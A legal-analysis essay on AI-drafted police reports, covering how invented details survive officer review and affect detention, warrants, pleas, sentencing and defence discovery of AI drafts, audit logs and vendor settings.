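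The frog in the Utah report was recognizable as an error without comparing the report with anything else. The film was Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, and the police were in Heber City. Sergeant Rick Keel told the television station FOX 13 that this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog essay, says that FOX 13 traced the text to Draft One, which the department was trying out alongside Code Four, and that the department responded by adding more review. No account suggests that the frog reached a prosecutor. The essay sensibly argues that absurd errors are the safest kind. It contrasts them with a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. That one-word change could justify a search or a shooting, and it would not look odd to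 a reader.

Forbes's public-records investigation, published in July 2026, covered a different Axon product, Form One, which fills in the fields of a report but does not write the narrative. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. In emails obtained by Forbes, officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on the recording. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the corrections. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool.

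Form One and Draft One do different jobs, and one of them was unfinished, so Form One's errors with names don't quite support Techdirt's conclusion that nobody should trust Draft One with a whole narrative. The Lafayette emails are more useful as evidence about review. Officers caught these errors again and again, probably because names and plates are easy to check. The officer has usually seen the driver's licence, and a wrong plate brings up the wrong car. An officer can't check whether a driver swayed in the same way, because no document lists it.

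### Errors that got through

There is much less evidence of errors that survived review, and the clearest example comes from prosecutors. In late 2024, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told Seattle-area police not to use AI for reports. It described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). The officer who signed the report presumably missed the error, since prosecutors saw the report, although it could have been a sample from a trial of the software. The office also warned that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*.

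Listing an officer who wasn't at the scene is a serious mistake in a police report because it invents a potential witness, and the defence might spend weeks trying to find out what that person saw. But a duty roster can expose this error. If the report invents a detail about the defendant's behaviour, there may be nothing to contradict it except the footage or the defendant's own word.

An error becomes public only after someone notices it, so the shortage of examples does not show that few errors get through. A collection of known errors will always make review look better than it is. Most cases end in a plea, often before anyone has compared the report with the recording line by line. When a department does not keep the AI draft, nobody can count the errors that officers removed. EFF argues that the AI draft and the officer's edited version should count as two records because they come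 from two parties.

The known errors therefore don't give an error rate, but they do show that a mistake tends to be exposed when it is absurd, when a document contradicts it, or when someone watches the footage. The transcript beside the draft is a weaker check than it looks. An officer who searched it for the source of the sentence about swaying would have found that nobody mentioned swaying. But software made the transcript too, and speech-recognition software also produces words nobody said, as the ACLU (2024) pointed out. If it transcribes "four" as "five", the draft will repeat the error, and comparing the two won't reveal it.

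### Why careful people miss them

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a computer produces even when it contradicts what one knows. Drivers show it when they follow a navigation app down a road they know is wrong. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, said on the RTI podcast that people watch a new tool closely at first, then grow comfortable with it and stop checking. If he is right, short trials with newly trained officers overstate how well officers will review drafts after a year of routine use.

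Errors are easier to miss when a draft is well written. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, described the temptation to skim a report because "it reads better than anything I could write". Murphy and O'Brien reported that an Oklahoma City officer called his draft "100% accurate" even though it contained a remark he did not remember hearing. He may have been right, but he could not confirm the remark from memory, so he seems to have trusted the tool.

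The closest experiment on reading AI-generated police reports is by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the same incident, and some received a version with false details. The false details impaired these readers' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it. The effect was stronger in people who identified strongly with the police.

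The researchers also tested two safeguards. One had participants actively monitor the report for errors, and the other showed them body-camera footage. According to the published abstract, both largely reduced the harm. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), uses the more guarded phrase "partial protection". The two descriptions are compatible, since a safeguard can remove most of an effect but not all of it.

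An officer might catch more errors than these participants did, or fewer. He was at the scene, so his memory should be richer than that of someone who read a summary. But he also presumably identifies with the police and may have handled three similar stops that week, which could make errors harder for him to notice. The experiment tested what people remembered and believed after reading, which is not quite the same as whether they would have corrected the text before signing it. Still, it gives some reason to think that how an officer reviews a draft matters. One who looks for mistakes, or has just watched the footage, should do better than one who reads the draft through and finds that it sounds right.

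Draft One's optional planted sentences try to force that kind of attention. An officer who finds an out-of-place sentence about a squirrel has shown that he read that far, but not that he would notice a plausible error, such as a report that a driver swayed when the video shows him standing still. A better test would plant believable false details, count how many the officer left in, and remove those before the report was filed. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, with false images of weapons. A department that did this could measure how often its officers miss plausible errors, and a judge could use that rate when deciding how much weight to give an officer's signature.

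Many departments may not be looking for such a figure. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, cites research on two US departments that routinely used a system to analyse body-camera audio even though no one had assessed its accuracy.

### Whether officers do better on their own

Officers make mistakes in reports they write without AI. They mishear people, confuse one stop with another and forget things by the end of a shift, and some lie. The makers of drafting tools can fairly ask whether AI-assisted reports are worse. In the 2026 study, supervisors approved only about one in five ordinary reports, which suggests that they are unimpressed with those too.

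Officers were using stock sentences in their reports long before language models. *No Man's Hand* notes that many officers and even whole agencies use boilerplate for common offences. An officer who pastes in "eyes bloodshot and watery" at every drink-driving arrest is doing much what the model did with the swaying, using a line that suits the type of incident whether or not it suits this one. But he knows the line is in his template and can be asked why he left it in. With an AI draft, he may never have noticed that he could choose whether to keep such a line.

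Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports a double-blind study in which Draft One narratives scored significantly better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Kulkarni and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, with 113 pairs of reports. Accuracy is not among the five qualities, so a narrative that falsely described the driver as swaying could still score well on all of them.

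The company examined mistakes and omissions in a separate study of racial bias, and could not detect a statistically significant difference between races. But the study compared drafts with other drafts, so a tool could pass while making many mistakes, as long as it made equally many for every race.

This leaves the 2026 study as the main independent comparison, and it measured how accurate reports seemed to supervisors. No published study seems to have checked AI-assisted and officer-written reports against footage and counted the errors in each. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support claims that the tools make reports either more or less accurate.

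Such a study would not be hard to design. Departments could randomly assign incidents to one method or the other, keep every AI draft, and have people who don't know which method produced a report mark each factual sentence as supported by the recording, contradicted by it or absent from it. They would also need to list important facts that the report left out, and to count a falsely reported threat as a worse error than a misspelled street name. Comparing the AI drafts with the final reports would then show what share of the tool's errors officers catch, which departments take for granted when they adopt the tool. The study could not check a statement that the officer smelled alcohol, because no recording can show that, so the officer would still be the only check on that sentence.

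## Relying on the report before trial or without one

Most officials who act on a police report never question the officer who signed it. A prosecutor can file a charge, one judge can keep a defendant in jail and another can sentence him, based only on the report. In the hypothetical drink-driving case, the sentence saying the driver swayed could influence each of them before anyone asks the officer whether he saw it.

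### Detention and charging

In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a judge must find probable cause after an arrest without a warrant. The case challenged Florida's practice of jailing people before trial on a prosecutor's written charge alone. The Court later set 48 hours as the normal limit for this finding. The California Supreme Court applied *Gerstein* to misdemeanours in 1975, and a first drink-driving offence is usually a misdemeanour.

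The judge can decide whether there is probable cause without hearing from both sides. In *Gerstein*, the Supreme Court held that informal procedures were reliable enough for this one question, and that the accused had no right to an appointed lawyer for it. The Court reasoned that probable cause is a low standard, so a judge seldom has to decide which of two witnesses to believe, and cross-examination would usually add too little to be worth requiring.

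That reasoning is sound if the main danger is a conflict between witnesses. But an AI draft may contain a fact that no witness reported. A judge reading the invented report would probably give the swaying as much weight as the smell of alcohol, since both look like things the officer noticed. Within 48 hours, probably no one outside the police will have watched the footage or asked for the AI draft.

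Prosecutors use the same report when they decide on charges, but they can refuse it for any reason. The King County prosecutors' ban on AI-assisted narratives covered ChatGPT as well as Draft One, according to GeekWire. But the ban depends on officers admitting they used AI, because experienced supervisors could not identify AI-assisted reports by reading them.

### Warrants

Suppose the driver refuses a breath test. The officer generally needs a warrant to take a blood sample, so he pastes his narrative into an affidavit and sends it to a judge.

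The judge applies the test from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and describing how they would travel to Florida and back. Detectives confirmed much of the travel, and a judge issued a search warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the warrant and held that a judge should consider all the circumstances together, including how an informant knows something and how truthful the informant is, and decide whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence in the place to be searched. The affidavit must contain enough facts for the judge to decide independently, and the decision cannot be a "mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others".

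*Gates* sets a lenient standard for probable cause, and an affidavit may rely on hearsay, so the passenger's remark about the four beers can count towards a warrant even if no jury would ever hear it. But the letter in *Gates* was openly anonymous, so the detectives knew they had to check it. The sentence about swaying also has no known source, but the affidavit presents it as a police officer's observation at the scene, so the judge has no reason to ask for corroboration.

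### Challenging the sentence about swaying

The blood test shows that the driver was over the limit. His lawyer then watches the footage, sees the driver standing still beside the car, and asks the court to exclude the test result because the affidavit was false.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) governs this request. Two detectives had sworn that they spoke to the defendant's colleagues about the clothes he usually wore. The defence said that the colleagues had never spoken to those detectives, though they might have spoken to another officer, and that what they had said was somewhat different from the sworn account. As with the sentence about swaying, the dispute was partly about where the information came from. The Court held that a defendant can challenge a sworn affidavit, but only after meeting several requirements.

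The driver's lawyer must identify the false passage and offer proof that it is false before the court will hold a hearing, so the lawyer cannot use the hearing to find out whether there was an error. *Franks*, as quoted in the Florida decision *Mathes v. State*, requires more than "a mere desire to cross-examine". The footage would be excellent proof, and the driver could add his own affidavit. If the camera was pointing elsewhere, the lawyer might have only the word of the driver, who is accused of having been drunk at the time.

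The lawyer must also allege that the officer lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. Meeting this requirement is the hardest part of the challenge when a machine made the error. Federal appeals courts commonly ask whether the officer had serious doubts about a statement or obvious reasons to doubt it. An officer who skimmed past a fluent sentence had no doubts, because he never thought about it. A court could well find that he was only negligent and reject the challenge.

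The AI draft makes the problem worse for the defence in one respect, because it would support the officer's claim that he made an honest mistake. It would prove that the tool wrote the sentence, which helps to explain how a false statement got into the affidavit. Without the draft, a judge who saw the footage might infer that the officer had invented the swaying.

The officer in the invented case is in a weaker position than one who never noticed the sentence. He read it, did not remember the driver swaying, and left it in because it sounded right. *Franks* explains that a truthful affidavit contains information "believed or appropriately accepted by the affiant as true". An officer can appropriately accept a colleague's account of what the colleague saw, but it is much harder to see how he can accept software's account of what he saw himself, particularly if he was warned in training that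 the software invents things. If department rules required him to check the draft against the footage and he didn't, the argument for recklessness is stronger still.

A prosecutor might answer that *Franks* concerns only the state of mind of the person who swears the affidavit, and does not cover a private informant's falsehoods. But a drafting tool is not much like a private informant, since the police chose it and paid for it. The Court also noted that police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a second officer who doesn't know it is false. That rule doesn't quite fit the driver's case, because the tool cannot lie deliberately.

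The defence could instead blame the department. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn but left in its computer records. The Supreme Court refused to exclude the evidence found in the search that followed, because the mistake was isolated negligence, but it said that recurring or systemic negligence might sometimes justify exclusion. A department that knew its AI drafts often contained invented observations, and still let officers swear to them unchecked, would be an obvious candidate for exclusion. To prove this, the defence would need error rates, which hardly any department seems to collect.

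Even a driver who proves the officer lied may not get a hearing, because the court next strikes out the false passage and denies the hearing if the rest still supports probable cause. Here, the judge would still have a car drifting over the centre line, the smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, a remark about four beers and a refused breath test. That is plainly enough for a blood warrant, so the driver loses regardless of the officer's state of mind.

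The result could change if the other evidence were weaker. Suppose the officer had stopped the car for a broken tail light, the driver's eyes were clear, the passenger said nothing and the affidavit relied on the smell and the swaying. A smell of alcohol shows that someone has been drinking, which is legal for most adult drivers up to a point. Without the swaying, the judge might well find too little evidence of impairment and hold a hearing. If the driver then proved by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the false statement was reckless and necessary to probable cause, the Supreme Court's rule would void the warrant and exclude the blood test.

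Such challenges sometimes succeed. In *United States v. Brown* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a bank-robbery suspect's DNA because the warrant affidavit was recklessly false. But the striking-out step means that an invented detail has no consequences in a strong case, so *Franks* does little to make officers check each sentence.

### The release of Anthony Quidera

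In autumn 2026, a judicial officer in Arizona refused to rely on an AI-assisted account at the detention stage, even though no one had brought a *Franks* challenge or proved that anything in the account was false.

According to the police report described in ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), a state trooper caught Anthony Quidera driving at around 100 miles per hour on Interstate 10 in Phoenix at about 12:33 a.m. on 29 October. The trooper reported smelling alcohol on Quidera's breath, finding several open containers in the car and seeing "six out of six" signs of intoxication in roadside sobriety tests. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) adds that the car had left its lane and was on the left median shoulder.

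The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure: "This report was generated with assistance from Truleo AI." It added that the content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections", and that all facts and statements were "based solely on the officer's account".

Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, handled Quidera's first appearance. He said that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether generative AI had authored the allegations, in whole or in part, and so could not determine probable cause "at this time". His written order gave the officer's observations and signature as examples of what AI might have authored. The signature is a puzzling example, because nothing in the coverage suggests that software had signed the statement. Fenzel may have meant only that he could not tell how much of the statement the officer was vouching for by signing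 it.

Fenzel ordered Quidera's release and made clear that the prosecution could continue. Hatchett's *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026) described the outcome accurately. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) called the outcome a dismissal, but also reported that Quidera still faced charges of drink-driving, speeding and having an open container. On 12 November, he did not appear for his arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges.

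Raul Garcia, who represents the Arizona Department of Public Safety, told ABC News that under the department's policy the trooper "remains the author of the report" and must answer for anything wrong or missing in it. Troopers must complete training before they use the tool. They must then compare each draft with the body-camera footage and other evidence, and fix any mistake about who did what, where and when. A supervisor also has to look over the result. This is a better procedure than most departments describe. But the disclosure mentioned none of it, and Garcia's account of the policy does not establish whether this trooper followed it.

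### The second case and the proposed wording

Fenzel dealt with another AI-assisted narrative soon afterwards. On 12 November, police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance. Her relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer disclosed that the report "was generated using Draft One by Axon", and said they had reviewed and edited it and believed it accurately reflected their recollection.

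This time Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage. He rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault because it required the victim to have reasonably feared imminent injury. According to the narrative, there had been no specific threats and the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. The AI disclosure was not a reason for that rejection, but it did affect the rest of his decision. He wrote that the evidence had limited weight because he had "limited information" about how far generative AI had contributed, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

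Prosecutors had already reacted to the Quidera order. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a proposed disclosure, while admitting that it did not know exactly what judges expected. An officer would declare that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. The officer would also declare that every fact came from their own investigation, that AI did not independently establish facts, determine probable cause or form investigative conclusions, and that the officer takes full responsibility for the report.

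An officer who dictates an account and asks software to tidy it might be able to sign the result honestly. An officer using Draft One probably could not, since the tool selects which facts from the recording to include. In the invented case, the declaration would be false because the tool added the swaying, and the officer would not know it was false. The passenger's remark is also doubtful, because the officer did not hear it and it came only from the recording.

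The proposal also closely resembles the assurance in Quidera's case that the facts were based solely on the officer's account. That assurance did not satisfy Fenzel, who wanted to know how much AI had contributed. A judge would learn more from a disclosure of whether the tool worked from dictation or camera audio, whether the officer replayed the footage, and which observations the officer remembers independently. Some states already require some disclosure, but a sentence admitting that an officer used AI gives a judge very little information about any particular fact.

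### Whether the signature should have been enough

Sean Harrington, who directs the AI and Legal Technology Lab at Arizona State University's law school, told the Phoenix Focal that the decision "didn't really seem to hold water". He said that no rule bars officers from using AI to draft a probable cause statement and that they remain responsible for the facts they include.

A good deal supports him. Lawyers routinely draft affidavits for witnesses, and courts treat the signed text as the witness's own. *Gates* lets a judge rely on an anonymous letter if the police have corroborated enough of it, and a named trooper who could be charged with perjury for lying is a far better source. The trooper's allegations were specific, and the disclosure attributed all of them to the trooper. Probable cause is also a low standard. If a judge may reject such a statement because software helped with the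 wording, a judge might also reject one from an officer who used a spelling checker with generative features.

The order could also encourage concealment. If the trooper had left out the disclosure, Fenzel would presumably have found probable cause on the same facts. Officers elsewhere may decide it is safer to leave it out, and judges will then know less than Fenzel did.

On the other side, a signature identifies who is responsible for a sentence, but it doesn't establish that anyone saw what the sentence describes. A lawyer can question the officer about that at trial, but the judge at a *Gerstein* determination has only the written report, so its source matters more. An "odor of an intoxicating beverage" and six signs out of six are also what a language model would be likely to write about a drink-driving stop, although officers wrote the same way before they had the software. Fenzel had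 to decide for himself whether the facts supported detention, and he could reasonably give less weight to a fact if he couldn't tell whether a trooper observed it or a language model generated it.

The disclosure's assurance about the officer's recollections does not fully answer this. Nobody told Fenzel that the trooper had read the draft closely, and the sentence may have been standard text in every such report. The Gilbert officer at least declared that they had reviewed and edited the narrative. That might explain why Fenzel found probable cause in one case and not the other, although the reports of his orders do not show that he drew this distinction.

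The statement should probably have been enough to establish probable cause. A judge needs some reason to doubt a sworn account, and the use of a drafting tool is a weak one when the officer has sworn that the facts are their own. But Fenzel was right that the disclosure left out something he needed to know. It would have been better to phone the trooper, put them under oath and ask what they had personally seen. That would have taken a few minutes and might have avoided a release. If a court cannot do this, the approach in the Gilbert case seems better, because it lets the judge give an AI-assisted account less weight without treating it as worthless. A commissioner's order does not bind other judges, so they can choose either approach.

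### Grand juries and preliminary hearings

In federal courts and many states, prosecutors take serious cases to a *grand jury*, a group of citizens who decide in private whether to issue a formal charge called an indictment. The defence lawyer is not in the room and no judge presides.

In *Costello v. United States* (1956), the grand jury that charged Frank Costello with tax evasion had heard only three government agents, none of whom had first-hand knowledge of the transactions they summarised. The Supreme Court upheld the indictment. It reasoned that letting defendants demand a preliminary trial over the quality of the grand jury's evidence would cause great delay for little benefit, because they would get a full trial anyway.

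So a detective who never met the driver could read the invented report to a grand jury, including the sentence about swaying. The jurors could ask questions, but the detective would know only what is in the report. The Court's assurance about a full trial also offers little protection to defendants who plead guilty, as most do.

A *preliminary hearing* gives the defence more opportunity to challenge the evidence. A judge decides in open court whether a felony case should go ahead, and the defence can usually cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses. But federal courts and many states allow hearsay at these hearings, so the witness may not be the arresting officer.

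California has put a useful limit on this. In 1990 its voters allowed experienced or specially trained officers to repeat other people's statements at these hearings. The following year, in *Whitman v. Superior Court*, prosecutors in a drink-driving case relied on an officer who had taken no part in the investigation and simply recited a colleague's report. The state's supreme court held that a mere "reader" of the report was not enough. The witness must know enough about the crime, or about how someone came to make the statement, to help the judge assess its reliability.

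The officer in the invented case stopped the car, smelled alcohol and saw the driver's eyes, so he is clearly more than a mere reader of his report as a whole. But he knows nothing about the swaying beyond what is written there. A lawyer could use the reasoning in *Whitman* to ask the judge to disregard that sentence unless the officer can say where it came from. This would extend *Whitman*, which was about a colleague's report, but the judge would have the same difficulty assessing the statement. The lawyer can make this argument only after learning which sentence to ask about.

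### Guilty pleas

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas produced 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state felony convictions. The figures came from Justice Department statistics for 2009 and 2006 respectively, and they leave out cases that prosecutors dropped. In the great majority of cases that end in a conviction, then, no jury watches a lawyer question the officer about the report.

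A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty may not know how weak the officer's account is. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), prosecutors offered Angela Ruiz a shorter sentence for importing marijuana if she gave up, among other things, her right to *impeachment material*, information that would help discredit a witness. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over such material before a plea. It reasoned that a defendant can plead voluntarily without knowing every weakness in the case against her.

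Prosecutors would probably classify the AI draft as impeachment material, because it shows that an officer signed sentences he did not write and may not have read. If a court agreed, *Ruiz* would let them withhold it until after the plea. The footage of the driver standing still, by contrast, is direct evidence of what happened. *Ruiz* did not decide whether prosecutors must disclose evidence of innocence before a plea, and the prosecutors in that case had promised in their offer to provide it. Lower courts disagree on this question.

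The distinction works badly for a sentence that a model invented. If the AI draft showed only that the officer had been careless, it would be ordinary impeachment material. But if there is no swaying in either the recording or the officer's memory, the draft shows that the prosecution has no evidence of it. The defence can fairly argue that this concerns the facts of the case and falls outside *Ruiz*.

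A defendant often doesn't need to know who wrote each sentence of the report, because he was there. If he is accused of making a threat, he knows whether he made it. But a driver who had been drinking may not know whether he swayed, and may believe the report over his own memory. If he is in jail and the prosecutor offers a plea that would let him go home that day, he may also accept it without caring who wrote each sentence.

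The plea can then make the error permanent. Before accepting it, a federal judge must find a *factual basis*, meaning some evidence that the defendant committed the crime. Many states have similar rules. California lets the lawyers agree that the police report supplies that basis. The report may be the only detailed account in the court file, and the conviction makes the report look as though someone tested it.

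### Probation and sentencing

If the driver was already on probation for another offence, the prosecutor can ask a judge to revoke that probation because of the new arrest, without first convicting him of drink-driving. The state usually needs to prove only that he more likely than not violated his probation, and the judge can then send him to prison.

Federal appeals courts have held that the Confrontation Clause does not apply at these hearings. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), a parole case, the Supreme Court held that due process gives a weaker right to confront and cross-examine witnesses, which the hearing officer can deny for good cause. The Court extended the same protections to probation the next year. Hearings can also use affidavits and other material that a trial court would exclude. Many judges weigh the reason for the officer's absence against how reliable the report seems.

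Detail makes a report seem more reliable, since a witness who gives particulars usually has a source for them. AI drafting weakens that inference because a model can easily produce plausible particulars, such as the swaying. A judge who excuses the officer from attending because the report is thorough may be relying on the tool's fluency. The driver's lawyer should object on that ground and insist that the officer attend, or at least that the judge watch the footage.

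At sentencing, the rules are looser still. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to rely on information from people whom the defendant had no chance to cross-examine. Federal sentencing guidelines require only that disputed information be reliable enough to support its "probable accuracy". Often a probation officer summarises the police report in a *presentence report*, a background document for the judge. The summary may repeat that the driver "was unsteady on his feet" and leave out the disclosure that AI drafted the original, even though the statement has by then passed through two people who don't claim to have seen it happen.

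Courts do set limits. Due process forbids a sentence based on materially false information, so the driver could use the footage to dispute the swaying. An Arizona appeals court applied a broader idea of fairness to AI material in September 2026, when it ordered a new sentencing for Gabriel Horcasitas, who had been convicted of manslaughter. The judge had considered an AI-generated video in which the dead victim appeared to address the court, and the appeals court found that this had made the procedure "fundamentally unfair", ABC News reported. Everyone in the courtroom could object to that video because they knew what it was, whereas a stock phrase in a presentence report doesn't alert anyone that AI may have written it.

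### Whether AI changes the basis of suspicion

The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, whose article on AI-assisted reports is the fullest treatment of these early stages, thinks the problem goes beyond individual errors. He argues that reasonable suspicion, probable cause and even proof beyond reasonable doubt developed around factual narratives written by officers, and that "AI-generative suspicion" is now replacing those narratives. He expects the greatest effect in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where police investigate little and grand juries play almost no part. He contrasts a narrow view of the report, as a tool for processing a case, with a broader view of it as a way to hold police accountable. Software can help process cases while weakening accountability, because the officer no longer has to work out and write down his own reasons for using the state's power.

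His claim is strongest for the judge who reads the report afterwards and weaker for the arrest itself. Courts judge an arrest by the facts the officer knew at the time, and the officer in the invented case decided to arrest the driver before the tool drafted the report. If he never saw any swaying, swaying could not have been one of his reasons for the arrest. But an AI draft can still add a justification afterwards, as Stanley warned, and a judge who sees only the report cannot tell the added reasons from the real ones.

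Ferguson also thinks the tools could lead to more arrests, because the prospect of paperwork gives officers a reason to let minor matters go. This is plausible, but it depends on the software saving a lot of time, and the randomised trial in Manchester found no significant saving. The effect may appear if later products save more time.

The main objection to Ferguson's argument is that officers relied on boilerplate long before AI. Mary Fan, a law professor, raises it in a Jotwell review of his article, and Ferguson accepts that much report-writing consists of filling in blanks. One department using Draft One found it hard to tell AI-generated reports from ordinary ones because officers mixed the two methods. Ferguson answers that writing the report still matters, because an officer who writes the first account takes responsibility for it in a way that an editor does not.

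That answer assumes a lot about an officer pasting in a template at the end of a shift. A more practical difference is that old-fashioned boilerplate is easy to expose. A defence lawyer can collect an officer's last fifty drink-driving reports and show the judge that every one describes the driver's eyes as "bloodshot and watery". A language model can phrase the same stock observation differently each time and place it among real details from the recording, so that it reads like something the officer noticed that night. The lawyer would then have to compare the facts alleged in each report instead of the wording. A judge might start asking for the footage if all fifty reports said the driver swayed.

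## Obtaining the AI draft and the record of edits

The driver's lawyer can't tell from the final report whether the tool or the officer added the sentence about swaying. The recording will show that nobody mentioned the driver's balance, but not where the sentence came from. The AI draft would show whether the tool wrote it or the officer added it later.

Four federal rules are relevant to the request. *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers documents and data that the government holds. The Jencks Act covers earlier statements by prosecution witnesses. Rule 17 allows subpoenas, including to companies such as Axon. Because these rules cover different material, the lawyer should name every item instead of asking for "the report and any drafts".

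| Item | What it could establish | Rule to cite first |
|---|---|---|
| Body-camera audio and video | Whether anything at the scene supports a sentence | Rule 16 |
| Machine transcript | Whether the software misheard someone | Rule 16 |
| AI draft | Whether the tool supplied a sentence | *Brady* |
| Record of edits | What the officer removed or added, and when | *Brady* |
| Officer's typed or spoken notes to the tool | Whether he gave the tool a fact that is not on the audio | Jencks Act |
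| Audit log | When he generated the draft and when he signed | Rule 16 |
| Department's settings | Which checks the department had switched on | Rule 16 |
| Vendor's standing instructions (the prompt) and the model version | Whether an expert can repeat the drafting | Rule 17 |

Draft One's audit log, which is easy to overlook, records the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest each time an officer requests a draft, according to Axon's user guide. A lawyer could therefore spot an officer who was blocked by the settings and then changed his answers to get a draft. EFF's 2025 investigation of Draft One found that a separate user log records when an officer opens a piece of evidence. With both logs, a lawyer may be able to tell whether the officer opened the footage before he signed, and can work out the longest he could have spent reviewing the draft. A missing signature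 entry doesn't prove that he never used the draft, because Draft One lets a user copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before asking for a signature.

The request for settings should specify the date of the report. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case Draft One Customized Rules* describes a planned feature that learns each department's style and formatting preferences over time, so the same recording could produce a different draft a few months later. A setting may also have failed. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around its safeguards at least three times.

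The model version matters if the lawyer wants an expert to run the audio through the tool again. If ten new drafts all describe the driver as swaying, the tool probably supplied that sentence in the original draft. If none of them does, that proves less, because a model can produce different text each time and the vendor may have replaced the model since.

### Evidence that helps the defence

In *Brady* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even in good faith. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied this to evidence that damages a witness's credibility. The prosecutor who tried that case didn't know that another prosecutor had promised the key witness he would not be charged, but the Court still ordered a new trial. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court added that prosecutors must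 find out what favourable evidence the police have. A prosecutor who has never seen the AI draft is therefore still responsible for it if the department kept it.

An AI draft isn't always favourable to the defence. It may be most useful when the officer deleted something from it. Suppose the draft said that the driver answered every question clearly, and the officer took that out. The deleted statement would help the defence as evidence about the driver, and its removal would help as evidence about the officer. In the invented case, the draft would help by showing that the mention of swaying came from the tool.

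Materiality is harder to establish. After a conviction, the driver would have to show a reasonable probability that the draft would have changed the result. If a blood test had put him over the limit, he would probably fail. If he had refused the breath test and the police had never obtained his blood, the officer's observations would be most of the evidence against him, so the draft could matter a great deal.

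*Brady* also depends on the prosecutor recognising what is favourable. A prosecutor may see nothing to disclose if the AI draft matches the final report word for word. But the match would show that the officer left an invented sentence in, so the lawyer should explain this in the request. Even then, under *Ruiz*, the prosecutor may be able to withhold impeachment material until after a plea.

### Documents and data under Rule 16

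Rule 16 lets the defendant inspect documents and data in the government's possession if they are material to preparing the defence, a standard that is easier to meet than materiality under *Brady*. But the rule exempts internal documents that a government agent made while investigating the case, and a prosecutor would argue that the AI draft is one of them.

The defence could reply that software made the draft and software is not a government agent. I don't expect most judges to accept that reply.

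An officer who presses a button to produce a draft has arguably made it, much as he makes a photograph with a camera. The exemption fits the department's settings less well, because the department would have them even if it had never stopped this driver.

Rule 16 also has a separate provision for any written record containing the substance of what the defendant said in answer to questions from someone he knew was a government agent. The exemption for internal documents does not apply to this provision. If the AI draft reports the driver's answers at the car window, his lawyer can ask for that part of the draft. Courts disagree about whether the provision covers an agent's rough notes when the finished report already gives the substance, and the Fifth Circuit has held that the finished report is enough. The lawyer's argument is stronger if the officer changed one of the driver's answers.

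State courts hear most drink-driving cases, and their disclosure rules are often broader than federal Rule 16. New York, for example, requires prosecutors to disclose police reports and officers' notes without a request. An AI draft fits more easily into a list like that than into Rule 16's categories.

The lawyer needs a subpoena for material that only the vendor has. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the request must identify specific material that is relevant and admissible. A request for "the standing instructions in force on the night of the arrest" might succeed, but a request for "all documents about the model" is very unlikely to.

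### Whether an AI draft is a witness statement

Under the Jencks Act, once a witness has testified for the prosecution, the defence can demand that witness's earlier statements on the same subject without showing that they would be helpful. If the government defies an order to produce a statement, the judge must strike the testimony or declare a mistrial. Rule 26.2 repeats this scheme and extends it to defence witnesses other than the defendant. It also applies at several kinds of hearing, including suppression, sentencing and probation revocation hearings. But a defendant who pleads guilty before any such hearing does so without having obtained any statements under the rule.

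The Act covers grand jury testimony, a written statement that the witness made and then signed, adopted or approved, and a substantially word-for-word recording or transcript of what the witness said.

In *Goldberg v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court considered how far the first category covers words that someone else wrote. Prosecutors in a mail-fraud case had taken notes while interviewing an important witness and, according to testimony, had read some of them back to him. The trial judge refused to order disclosure because the notes were lawyers' work product. The Supreme Court held that a lawyer's notes can be the witness's statement if the witness adopted or approved them, and sent the case back to determine whether he had. It cautioned that a lawyer who merely checks the general substance with a witness has not obtained approval of the notes.

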